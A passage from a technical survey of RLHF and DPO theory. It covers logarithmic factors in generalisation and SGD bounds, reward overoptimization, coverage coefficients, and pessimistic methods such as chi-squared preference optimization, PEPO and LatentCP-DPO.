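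Covering numbers also appear in sample complexities for RLHF. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves an upper bound on the number of samples needed that is proportional to the log covering number of the reward class, $\log N(\epsilon)$. When the feedback consists of numerical ratings, it also proves a lower bound proportional to $\log N(\epsilon)$. With $d$ parameters, $\log N(\epsilon)$ contains $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The lower bound doesn't show that this logarithm is unavoidable for every reward class, because it only establishes that hard problems exist for some class. For bounded linear rewards, the squared error in the data norm has the rate $d/n$ without a logarithm.

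The theorem for *LatentCP-DPO* has an estimation term of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$, again with no $\log n$, and a lower bound with the same dependence on $d/n$. It assumes bounded scores and a condition on the complexity of the policies close to the best one. A proof restricted to these policies doesn't need to cover candidates that the data have already ruled out. Anyone using the theorem still has to show that their policy class satisfies the complexity condition.

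### Bounds based on the size of the weights

Counting parameters is discouraging for a network with billions of them, so many theorems limit the size of the weights instead. The log covering number then typically grows as $(V/\epsilon)^2$, where $V$ combines the norms of the layers. Its square root is $V/\epsilon$, and the integral becomes

$$\int_\alpha^1\frac{V}{\epsilon}\,d\epsilon=V\log\frac1\alpha .$$

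This is infinite at $\alpha=0$, so the proof has to stop at some $\alpha>0$. Stopping at $\alpha=1/\sqrt n$ adds only $4/\sqrt n$ and leaves an error of order $V\log n/\sqrt n$, now with a full logarithm.

The factor $\log n$ comes from the number of levels of precision. Each time $\epsilon$ halves, the steps become half as long but the square root of the log covering number doubles, so every level adds the same amount, about $V/\sqrt n$. Going from precision 1 to $1/\sqrt n$ takes 6.6 halvings at $n=10{,}000$ and 10 at a million. With $d$ parameters, however, the finer levels add less and less, and the total stays finite.

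*Approximation and Estimation for High-Dimensional Deep Learning Networks* (2018) works this out for networks with $L$ layers and a bound $v$ on their weights. Up to a constant, the bound is

$$\frac{\log n}{\sqrt n}\times L\,v\,\sqrt{L\log q+\log m},$$

where $q$ is the width and $m$ the number of inputs. Depth and weight size multiply the logarithm, while width only enters through a logarithm of its own. If the network is wider than about $L^2v^2n$, this number takes the place of $q$, which adds another $\sqrt{\log n}$. The covering bound in *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) has a similar extra factor, $\log(nW/\epsilon)$ up to constants and norms, with $W$ measuring the network's size. Inserting it in the integral gives $(\log n)^{3/2}/\sqrt n$.

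This logarithm can be exchanged for a parameter count. *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) derives two bounds for residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input. In the first bound, the integral becomes the sum $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{n-1}$, which is less than $\log n+0.58$, and this sum is multiplied by norms. The second bound scales instead with the square root of the number of parameters.

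For linear rewards, the logarithm comes entirely from the integral. Suppose the weights have length at most $\Lambda$ and each feature difference $z_i$ has length at most $c$. With random signs $s_i$, the Rademacher complexity is

$$\mathbb E\sup_{\|w\|\le\Lambda}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\langle w,z_i\rangle=\frac{\Lambda}{n}\,\mathbb E\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n s_iz_i\Big\|\;\le\;\frac{\Lambda c}{\sqrt n}.$$

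The last step works because the random signs cancel the cross terms on average. The argument avoids $\log n$ because it uses no cover or integral, even though the covering number of this class grows at the rate that makes the integral diverge. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses the same direct approach to bound the error of a linear reward model through its Rademacher complexity. For deep networks, proofs that handle one layer at a time can also avoid $\log n$, though they use different norms of the weights and their dependence on depth may be worse.

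No theorem about neural reward models or language-model policies seems to get its $\log n$ from this integral. Most post-training theory uses a linear reward or leaves the complexity of the class unspecified, and a $\log n$ may reappear when someone works out that complexity for a real network.

### Scores without an upper limit

Hoeffding's inequality needs a cap on the scores. Theorems about rewards usually assume one, but a policy can give a response a probability very close to zero, so $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ has no upper limit. The usual remedy is truncation. Suppose that the chance of a score above $t$ is at most $e^{-t/s}$ for some scale $s$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, none of the $n$ scores then exceeds $s\log(n/\delta)$. Capping the scores at this level changes their expected value by at most $s\delta/n$, and Hoeffding's inequality with the cap as the range gives

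$$\text{error}\;\lesssim\;s\,\log\frac n\delta\;\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The DPO loss, for example, depends on $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over responses sampled from the reference policy is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the log-ratio of any fixed policy therefore exceeds $t$ with probability at most $e^{-t}$. Among 10,000 responses from the reference policy, there is at least a 95% chance that none has a log-ratio above 12.2, no matter how long the responses are. No similar bound limits how negative the log-ratio can be, because a policy can make a response far less likely than the reference policy does, and doing this to rejected responses lowers the DPO loss.

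The factor $\log n$ can matter much less for the log-probability of a whole response. If a policy can produce $A$ different responses, the chance that it samples one with $-\log\pi>t$ is at most $Ae^{-t}$, so the cap has to be $\log A+\log(n/\delta)$. With 500-token responses and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $\log A$ is about 5,760 while $\log(n/\delta)$ is again only 12, so the cap depends mostly on response length.

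For a single policy, using Bernstein's inequality instead of Hoeffding's removes the logarithm from the main term. Hoeffding's bound depends on the cap, even though scores near the cap are rare and contribute little to the variance. Bernstein's bound uses the variance, which is at most $2s^2$ for non-negative scores with this tail, and the cap appears only in a term of order $1/n$. With $s=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the Hoeffding bound is about 0.17 and the Bernstein bound is about 0.04. Extending this to a class of policies is harder because the variance must be bounded for every policy in the class.

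Most post-training theorems avoid the problem by assuming bounded rewards or bounded log-ratios, and a clear example that truncates at order $\log n$ is hard to find. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyses clipping, but as part of training, where practitioners estimate the KL penalty from sampled log-ratios and clip the extreme ones. Clipping at a fixed level adds no $\log n$ factor but leaves a bias, and raising the level with $\log n$ to remove that bias would bring the factor back.

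### Stability and a logarithm that lasted until 2026

Another way to control overfitting relies on the stability of the training procedure rather than on the class of candidates. A training procedure is uniformly stable with parameter $\kappa$ if replacing one training example changes the loss of the trained model on any example by at most $\kappa$. When $\kappa$ is small, the model's loss cannot depend heavily on which examples happened to be sampled, so its training loss should be close to its expected loss. For losses between 0 and 1, the question is how the gap between the two depends on $\kappa$.

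In 2002, Bousquet and Elisseeff bounded the gap by following how it changes when one example changes, which gives a term of order $\kappa\sqrt n$. This is enough when $\kappa$ is of order $1/n$. When $\kappa$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$, as it is for some regularised methods whose penalty shrinks as the data grow, the bound does not shrink as $n$ grows. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) replaced $\kappa\sqrt n$ with $\sqrt\kappa$. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) made the dependence on $\kappa$ linear but introduced two logarithmic factors. *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) removed one of them, and *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung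 and Nguyen, 2026) removed the other.

The table evaluates the five bounds at $\kappa=1/\sqrt n$ and $\delta=0.05$, with every constant set to 1.

| Year | Bound on the gap | $n=10{,}000$ | $n=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $(\kappa\sqrt n+1/\sqrt n)\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$ | 1.75 | 1.73 |
| 2018 | $(\sqrt\kappa+1/\sqrt n)\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$ | 0.19 | 0.056 |
| Early 2019 | $\kappa\log n\,\log(n/\delta)+\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ | 1.14 | 0.23 |
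| Late 2019 | $\kappa\log n\,\log(1/\delta)+\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| 2026 | $\kappa\log(1/\delta)+\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ | 0.047 | 0.0047 |

The gap cannot exceed 1, so the values above 1 are uninformative. The 2018 bound falls only as $n^{-1/4}$, but at 10,000 examples it is smaller than both bounds from 2019, because logarithmic factors can outweigh a better power of $n$ until $n$ is large.

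The proof from late 2019 divides the sample into groups, repeatedly doubles their size and adds the same amount to the bound at each of about $\log_2 n$ levels, much as the entropy integral did. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen avoid this level-by-level sum. They split each example's contribution to the gap into a part that depends on that example alone and a part that depends on its interaction with the others. The first part is an ordinary sum of independent terms and has the usual $1/\sqrt n$ error. For the interaction part, they first assume that the data are random signs and bound all levels together with an exponential moment. They then extend the result to arbitrary data by pairing every example with an independent copy and choosing between the two by coin flip.

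Between the main inequalities of the two papers, the coefficient of the interaction term falls from about $17\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ to 16, a factor of about 15 at $n=10{,}000$. No proof can remove $\kappa$ itself, because Liu and Lu, in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020), construct stable procedures with a gap of order $\kappa+1/\sqrt n$. The remaining constants are large. At $\delta=0.05$, the explicit bound of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen is about $448\kappa+8.6/\sqrt n$, so with $\kappa=1/\sqrt n$ it only drops below 1 at around 209,000 examples.

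At least two post-training papers use the version with $\log n$. Li and colleagues apply it to RLHF with known rewards, where the stability is of order $1/\sqrt n$ and $n$ is the number of prompts. The logarithm is multiplied by the caps on the weights and features and by a factor that grows when the prompts cover some feature directions poorly. Substituting the 2026 version would remove $\log n$ from their theorem for the exact optimum, because the proof uses the stability result as stated. Their theorem for stochastic gradient ascent relies on a weaker kind of stability that holds only with high probability, so the substitution does not automatically work there.

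*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same bound to an objective based on IPO, which is similar to DPO but uses a squared loss instead of a log loss. The paper calls stability of order $1/n$ unrealistic in its setting and treats $1/\sqrt n$ as the case that matters in practice. Its stability parameter contains the square root of the number of possible responses. For free text, this number is so large that removing $\log n$ would do little to make the bound useful.

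### The last step of stochastic gradient descent

So far the logarithms have come from the data, but optimisation can add one too. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the model using the gradient on one random example at a time. If the loss is convex, the average of the models over $T$ steps has an excess loss of order $1/\sqrt T$. When every step uses a fresh example, $T$ equals $n$. In practice, people usually keep the last model instead of the average.

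Let $G$ be the largest possible gradient, $D$ the distance from the starting point to the best model and $h$ a constant step size. Write $S_k$ for the expected excess loss averaged over the last $k+1$ models. Starting from any one of the models, noise can push the average loss of that model and its successors at most $hG^2/2$ above the starting loss. Dropping the first of the last $k+1$ models from the average can therefore raise it only slightly:

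$$S_{k-1}\;\le\;S_k+\frac{hG^2}{2k}.$$

Repeating this until only the last model remains gives the sum $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots$, which is about $\log T$. With $h=D/(G\sqrt T)$, the bound on the average model is $DG/\sqrt T$. The bound on the last model is larger by a factor of about $1+\frac12\log T$, which is nearly 6 at $T=10{,}000$. The logarithm is multiplied by the distance to the optimum and the gradient size, not by the number of parameters.

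*Tight Analyses for Non-Smooth Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) proves that, with the usual step sizes, $\log T/\sqrt T$ is the right order for the last model's error on convex losses with bounded gradients, so a better proof cannot remove the logarithm. *Making the Last Iterate of SGD Information Theoretically Optimal* (2019) removes it by changing the schedule. The step size stays constant for the first half of training and is then cut in stages, which brings the last model's error down to order $1/\sqrt T$. Reducing the step size late in training is also common for language models, but their losses are not convex, so neither theorem applies directly.

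Post-training theory mostly avoids guarantees for the last model. In their analysis of stochastic gradient ascent, Li and colleagues select the model with the smallest gradient of all those visited and note that guarantees for the last one typically need stronger assumptions. Their convergence bound still has a factor of $\log T/\sqrt T$, but its logarithm comes from the step sizes. The step size at step $t$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, and the noise adds up in proportion to the squared step sizes, which gives the sum $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots$ again. A constant step size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ would avoid the logarithm. It is unclear whether any theorem specific to post-training contains a logarithm that comes from using the last model.

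### Two half-logarithms from learning online

If the learner chooses which responses to compare as it goes, a logarithm can build up over the rounds. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) analyses such a method with linear rewards and one comparison per round. Let $z_t$ be the feature difference of the comparison in round $t$, and let $\Sigma_t=\lambda I+\sum_{i<t}z_iz_i^\top$ summarise the earlier comparisons, where $\lambda$ is a regularisation constant. The shortfall in round $t$ is at most about $\rho\,u_t$, where the confidence radius $\rho$ bounds how far the estimated weights can be from the true ones, and $u_t=\sqrt{z_t^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}z_t}$ measures how unfamiliar the new comparison is.

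The first half-logarithm comes from $\rho$. The estimate has to be good in all $T$ rounds, and a union bound over the rounds turns $\log(1/\delta)$ into $\log(T/\delta)$. By itself this only adds a number like 12 to $d$. But the proof also chooses $\lambda$ of order $d\log(T/\delta)$, so that the observed feature differences reliably represent those the policies would produce on average. This choice enlarges the radius to

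$$\rho\approx\frac1\gamma\sqrt{d\log(T/\delta)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the curvature constant that shrinks exponentially with the reward cap. At $T=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the radius is about 3.5 times what it would be if the logarithm were only added to $d$.

The second half-logarithm comes from adding up the unfamiliarity. With a single feature, $\lambda=1$ and $z_t=1$ in every round, $u_t^2=1/t$, so the sum of the squares is about $\log T$. For $d$ features, a result called the elliptical potential lemma bounds this sum by a constant times $d\log(1+T/(d\lambda))$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

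$$\text{regret}\;\lesssim\;\rho\sum_{t=1}^T u_t\;\le\;\rho\sqrt{T\sum_{t=1}^T u_t^2}\;\lesssim\;\frac{d}{\gamma}\sqrt T\,\log T .$$

The average shortfall per round is of order $(d/\gamma)\log T/\sqrt T$. The single-feature example also shows that part of the logarithmic factor can be an artefact of Cauchy-Schwarz. In that example, $\sum u_t = \sum 1/\sqrt t$ grows as $2\sqrt T$, with no logarithm. At $T=10{,}000$ the sum is about 199, while Cauchy-Schwarz gives 313. No such direct calculation is available with many features and comparisons that depend on earlier answers.

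The large $\lambda$ also delays the point at which the bound on the average shortfall starts to behave like $\log T/\sqrt T$. With $d=4{,}096$, typical of a last layer, and the remaining constants equal to 1, $d\lambda$ is close to 400 million at the relevant values of $T$. The bound barely falls until the number of comparisons approaches that level.

### What log n over root n looks like in numbers

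| $n$ | $1/\sqrt n$ | $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ | $\log n/\sqrt n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.092 |
| 100,000 | 0.0032 | 0.011 | 0.036 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0037 | 0.0138 |

Increasing $n$ from 10,000 to 1 million reduces $1/\sqrt n$ tenfold, but $\log n/\sqrt n$ only 6.7-fold. The logarithm has a larger effect on the sample size needed to reach a given error. At the rate $\log n/\sqrt n$, an error of 0.1 takes about 8,100 examples instead of 100, and an error of 0.01 takes about 2.1 million instead of 10,000.

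On a plot with logarithmic axes, $1/\sqrt n$ is a straight line with slope $-\frac12$. The slope of $\log n/\sqrt n$ is

$$-\frac12+\frac1{\log n},$$

which is about $-0.41$ at $n=100{,}000$ and approaches $-0.5$ very slowly. Anyone who fits a power law to such a curve will therefore find a slower rate than the true one. A power law through the values at 10,000 and a million has exponent $-0.41$ and misses the value at 100,000 by only 2%, less than the noise in most experiments. If it is extended to 100 million examples, it overestimates the error by 12%.

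Confirming that a logarithm is absent is just as hard. In simulations with 24 and 32 features, Li and colleagues plot suboptimality against $1/\sqrt n$ and take the result as support for that rate, although the bound they prove also contains $\log n$. Over a narrow range of $n$, the logarithm changes so little that a curve with it can look nearly straight on such a plot. Preference datasets don't offer a wide range either. According to Xiong and colleagues, the developers of Llama 2 began with about 1.5 million open-source comparisons.

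## How does reward error become policy error?

The bounds for reward models hold on pairs like those in the data, but a policy trained on the fitted reward favours the responses that score highest, including any that the reward model overrates. The policy's true quality can therefore fall while its score keeps rising, a problem known as overoptimization.

### A response that wins by luck

Zhu and colleagues' counterexample has one prompt and four responses. Two features affect the reward, with true weights $-1$ and $0.1$.

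| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0) | −1 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Annotators compare $a_1$ with $a_2$ in $n-1$ cases and $a_2$ with $a_3$ only once, where $a_2$ wins with probability 0.27. When $a_2$ wins, maximum likelihood almost always makes the first weight positive, which places $a_1$ above $a_4$ and $a_2$ above $a_3$. The greedy policy then picks $a_1$ or $a_2$ and loses at least 1 compared with $a_4$. Its expected suboptimality is therefore about 0.26 or more, above the 0.1 in the theorem. One step of the published proof needs $n$ above 500, but working out the likelihood directly shows that the result also holds for smaller $n$.

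The example depends on keeping the number of comparisons between $a_2$ and $a_3$ at one as $n$ grows. If these comparisons made up even 1% of the data, the greedy policy would eventually choose well. The theorem therefore does not establish how greedy optimisation behaves on a fixed source of data.

The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues scores each policy by

$$\hat J(\pi)=\langle\hat\theta,\bar\phi_\pi-v\rangle-\rho\,\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)\big\| ,$$

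where $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses and $\rho$ is the error bound for the fitted weights, of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. The vector $v$ is a baseline that shifts all policies equally, here the features of $a_3$. For $a_1$, the length multiplying $\rho$ is about $\sqrt n$, because only one comparison involves the first feature, so the penalty does not shrink as $n$ grows. For $a_4$ the length is about 1 and the penalty falls as $1/\sqrt n$. The data never contain $a_4$, but it differs from $a_3$ in the same way as $a_1$ differs from $a_2$, and annotators compared those two $n-1$ times.

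To see why this works in general, leave out the baseline, which cancels, and split the suboptimality into three parts:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat J$. The last bracket is at most zero with high probability, because $\hat J$ underestimates the value of every policy. The remaining error, at the best policy, is at most $2\rho$ times that policy's length. If the length stays bounded, the suboptimality is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. Without the penalty, the last bracket can be large and positive, since the greedy policy tends to choose responses whose rewards the model overestimates.

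### The coverage coefficient

For rewards that are not linear, theorists usually measure coverage with probabilities instead of features. Suppose that both responses in every comparison come from the reference policy. Let $e(x,y)$ be the error of the fitted reward, minus its average over reference responses to the same prompt, since comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level. The error in a policy's estimated advantage over the reference policy is the average of $e$ over the policy's own responses. Reweighting this average and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

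$$\big|\mathbb E_{\pi}[e]\big|=\left|\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,e\right]\right|\le\sqrt{C^\pi}\,E,\qquad C^\pi=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^2\right]=\mathbb E_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right],$$

where $E^2$ is the average of $e^2$ over reference responses, or half the mean squared error of the fitted gaps over independent pairs. The number $C^\pi$ is the coverage coefficient. It is 1 for the reference policy itself and larger for any other.

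Suppose there is only one prompt, and the policy always gives the best response, which has reference probability 0.001. The coefficient is then 1,000, so the bound on the policy's error is about 32 times $E$. An $E$ of 0.02 would only guarantee an error below 0.63. Since $E$ falls as $1/\sqrt n$, the same guarantee needs 1,000 times as many comparisons as it would with a coefficient of 1. It needs more because the best response is rare in the data. Of the 20,000 responses in 10,000 comparisons, only about 20 are the best one.

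The actual error can be much smaller, because Cauchy-Schwarz is tight only if all the reward error is on the responses that the policy favours. But Zhu and colleagues' lower bound shows that the coverage factor $\Lambda$ is unavoidable on some problems. In their hard example, only a fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ of the $n$ comparisons determine the best response. This leaves about $n/\Lambda^2$ useful comparisons, which gives the $\Lambda/\sqrt n$ in the bound.

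With free text, a single response has a tiny probability under the reference policy. If that policy gives each of 500 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-23}$, so a policy that always produces it has a coefficient of about $10^{23}$. But a policy can improve without concentrating on one response. If it samples from the reference policy and keeps only responses in a set with total probability 0.001, its coefficient is 1,000, regardless of response length.

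### One good policy or every policy

A method that maximises the fitted reward could select any policy in its class $\Pi$, so its guarantee usually depends on the largest $C^\pi$ in the class (all-policy coverage). Pessimistic methods aim for a guarantee that depends only on the coefficient of the comparison policy (single-policy coverage).

The comparison policy need not be the best one. Suppose a pessimistic method loses at most $0.01\sqrt{C^\pi}$ relative to every policy $\pi$. If one policy has a value of 0.9 and a coefficient $C^\pi$ of 1,000, the learned policy's value is at least 0.58. If another has a value of 0.8 and a coefficient of 4, the lower bound rises to 0.78. The reference policy has a coefficient of 1, so training can make the model at most 0.01 worse than it was at the start.

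Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether overoptimization happens because the data lack the necessary information or because existing methods use the data poorly. If a pessimistic method can succeed on the same data with only single-policy coverage, then existing methods are at least part of the cause.

### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

RLHF and DPO already penalise moving away from the reference policy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their analysis justifies this penalty in theory, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. Huang and colleagues agree with the aim but show that the KL penalty grows too slowly relative to the possible reward error. If a policy makes all its responses $k$ times as likely as the reference policy does, its KL divergence is $\log k$, while its possible reward error is $\sqrt k\,E$.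 Increasing $k$ from 1,000 to a million doubles the penalty but multiplies the possible error by about 32.

Their example has two equally likely prompts and four responses, A to D. For the second prompt, the true rewards are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C and D. The reference policy gives A half the time, B and C with probability $1/(2n)$ each, and D otherwise. DPO chooses between the true reward function and one that swaps the rewards of B and C. For large $n$, there is a 37% chance that no comparison for the second prompt includes B or C. In that case, both reward functions fit the data equally well, and DPO may choose the wrong one.

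With $n=10{,}000$ and $\beta=0.05$, the policy for the wrong reward function answers the second prompt with C 69% of the time, although C is worthless and no annotator has seen it there. Raising $\beta$ above $1/(2\log n)$, which is 0.054 here, makes C less likely. But for the first prompt, A is better than the other responses by only about $0.35/\log n$, and with $\beta$ that large the policy still gives one of the worse responses at least a third of the time. So for any $\beta$, the loss relative to always answering A is at least of order $1/\log n$ with constant probability. Always answering A has a coverage coefficient of only 2, so a method with single-policy coverage should lose only about $1/\sqrt n$.

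The gap between the two rates matters less at realistic sample sizes than the notation suggests. For large $\beta$, the proven lower bound is $\log 2/(16\log n)$, which is 0.005 at $n=10{,}000$, and halving it requires squaring $n$. The loss at small $\beta$ is more serious. It is at least 1/16 in the proof and about 0.18 in the example with $\beta=0.05$. As in Zhu and colleagues' example, the problem changes with $n$, so the result does not show that DPO converges this slowly on a fixed problem. Huang and colleagues prove the same lower bound for a variant that adds a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss. Earlier guarantees for that variant assumed that the reward class is convex, which is not true of neural networks.

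### Chi-squared preference optimization

A penalty proportional to $C^\pi$ grows fast enough. For any $\beta>0$,

$$\sqrt{C^\pi}\,E\;\le\;\beta C^\pi+\frac{E^2}{4\beta},$$

because a geometric mean is never larger than an arithmetic mean. Subtracting $\beta C^\pi$ from the fitted value of a policy therefore gives a lower estimate of its true value, up to the same small constant $E^2/(4\beta)$ for every policy. Maximising this estimate and repeating the three-part argument gives

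$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}\,E+\beta C^{\pi^*}+\frac{E^2}{4\beta}.$$

Setting $\beta=E/(2\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}})$ makes the right side $2\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}\,E$, which depends on the coverage of only one good policy, $\pi^*$. Up to a constant and a scale factor, $C^\pi$ is the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the reference policy.

Huang and colleagues turn this penalty into a method as simple as DPO, called chi-squared preference optimization or χPO. In DPO, the probability ratio $z=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ enters the loss through the link function $\log z$. χPO replaces it with

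$$\phi(z)=z+\log z$$

and clips the resulting reward gap to between $-2R$ and $2R$. The term $z$ comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm comes from a KL penalty, which χPO keeps because a chi-squared penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and the formula that recovers the reward from the policy then breaks down.

The new link reduces how much a high reward can raise a response's probability. Under the KL penalty, the best policy can raise it by a factor of order $e^{R/\beta}$, while under the combined penalty the factor is at most of order $1+R/\beta$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, these are about 500 million and 21. In the example above, with the same wrong reward function and the same $\beta$, the χPO policy gives response C 0.05% of the time, compared with 69% for DPO.

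For a finite policy class and a suitable $\beta$, Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} ,$$

where $V\ge R$ caps the reward gaps implied by the policies in the class. The theorem assumes that the reference policy generated the data, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the class contains the best policy under the combined penalty. The factor $e^{2R}$ is 7 at $R=1$ and about 3,000 at $R=4$, and the number of comparisons needed grows with its square. For more general preferences, which may be cyclic, Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve single-policy coverage.

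$\beta$ is also hard to choose because its best value depends on the unknown coefficient $C^{\pi^*}$. Setting $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ avoids this dependence but replaces $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$ with $C^{\pi^*}$ in the bound. For a coefficient of 1,000, this makes the bound about 32 times as large.

The cap $V$ limits every probability ratio in the class to order $V/\beta$. Huang and colleagues argue that this does not assume the problem away, because any class of bounded rewards produces such policies through the new link function, so the limit comes from the method and not from the data. A similar limit for DPO would have to be of order $e^{R/\beta}$ to include its best policy, which would make the guarantee useless at small $\beta$.

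In their experiment, Huang and colleagues trained models to summarise text, with three random seeds per setting. The table gives win rates in percent.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual setting of $\beta=0.05$ and one epoch, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. But χPO degrades much less when someone trains for too long or sets $\beta$ too low. This fits the theory, though a practitioner who tunes DPO carefully may gain little from χPO.

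### Pessimism without knowing the data distribution

χPO needs to know how likely each response was under the policy that produced the data. Often nobody outside a company can compute this. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* proposes a method for this case, PEPO.

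PEPO splits the comparisons into $L$ equal parts and trains one DPO-like policy on each, with a loss that slightly shrinks the estimated reward gaps. After a correction for each policy's average score on the prompt, the probability of a response is proportional to the smallest probability that any of the $L$ policies assigns to it. A response therefore needs support from all of them. A lucky comparison falls into only one part of the data, so it can raise the estimate of only one policy. If each policy has a one-in-four chance of underestimating a given reward gap, the chance that none does is $0.75^L$. The theorem's choice, $L=3.5\log(|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2/\delta)$, is about what this calculation would require for $|\mathcal X|$ prompts and $|\mathcal A|$ responses. The resulting bound is

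$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{C^*e^{R}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where $C^*$ is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy under the unknown data distribution. The method does not need to know $C^*$ either. Since $e^R$ is under the root, the error grows as $e^{R/2}$, or 7 at $R=4$, compared with about 3,000 for the factor $e^{2R}$ in the χPO bound. The paper cites a conjecture that some exponential dependence on $R$ is unavoidable with a fixed dataset.

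However, the theorem covers only finite lists of prompts and responses, and data about one response is not used to learn about another. With 1,000 prompts and ten possible responses, $|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2$ is 100,000, and for free text it is many orders of magnitude larger. In the same setting, the χPO bound has one fewer factor of $|\mathcal A|$. The paper leaves open whether a DPO-like method can achieve single-policy coverage for general policy classes without knowing the data distribution.

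For 1,000 prompts, ten responses and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem requires $L=51$ policies, but two or three were enough to stabilise win rates in the experiments with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. On UltraFeedback, PEPO beat the initial Llama model in 76% of comparisons and the initial Mistral model in 87%, against 71% and 83% for χPO, with each method at its best epoch. These results come from an approximation that combines the policies token by token. The exact method draws whole responses and rejects some of them, which gave a higher win rate but took longer. Both versions produce a combination of several models, which is hard to use as the starting point for further training.

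### Pessimism from conformal calibration

*LatentCP-DPO* uses a different kind of pessimism. It trains a pilot policy on some of the labelled comparisons, then applies conformal prediction to the rest. Conformal prediction builds sets of possible outcomes that contain the true one with a chosen frequency. For a pair of responses, the set may contain one preference label or both. The method converts these sets into ranges of plausible reward gaps. It then trains the final policy on new, unlabelled pairs, using the worst preference probabilities that the ranges allow.

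Suppose the user accepts a 2% error rate for the label sets and a 20% error rate for the reward ranges. If a set contains only one label, the opposite label may still have a probability of up to $0.02/0.20=0.1$, so the objective favours a predicted win rate of 90% rather than 100%. If the set contains both labels, the objective favours a gap of zero, which can discard a lot of information. For example, if annotators split 70 to 30 on every pair, a 2% error rate allows at most about 7% of the sets to contain a single label, and the objective pulls the gaps for most other pairs towards zero.

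Besides the bounded scores and the complexity condition mentioned earlier, the guarantee assumes that the preference model is correct and the calibration data are representative. Its bound on the penalised suboptimality is proportional to $1/\beta$ times the sum of the policy class's error in representing the true gaps, the uncertainty left by the conformal sets, and the estimation error, which falls as $1/n_{\text{opt}}$. Here $n_{\text{opt}}$ is the number of unlabelled pairs, so the rate does not show how many human labels the method needs. A constant in the bound also depends on the cap on the reward gaps.

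More unlabelled data cannot remove the conformal error, because the paper's lower bound contains a bias that remains as $n_{\text{opt}}$ grows. In its synthetic experiments, the suboptimality levels off above zero. The coverage coefficient is also weaker than in the χPO theorem, because it takes the worst case over all candidate policies. The method is pessimistic about how strongly annotators prefer one response to another, which alone does not keep the policy away from rare responses. In the main experiment, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method predicted 66.6% of pairwise preferences correctly, compared with 66.5% for DPO. Its prediction sets for complete rankings were about 3% smaller.

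### Noisy and private labels

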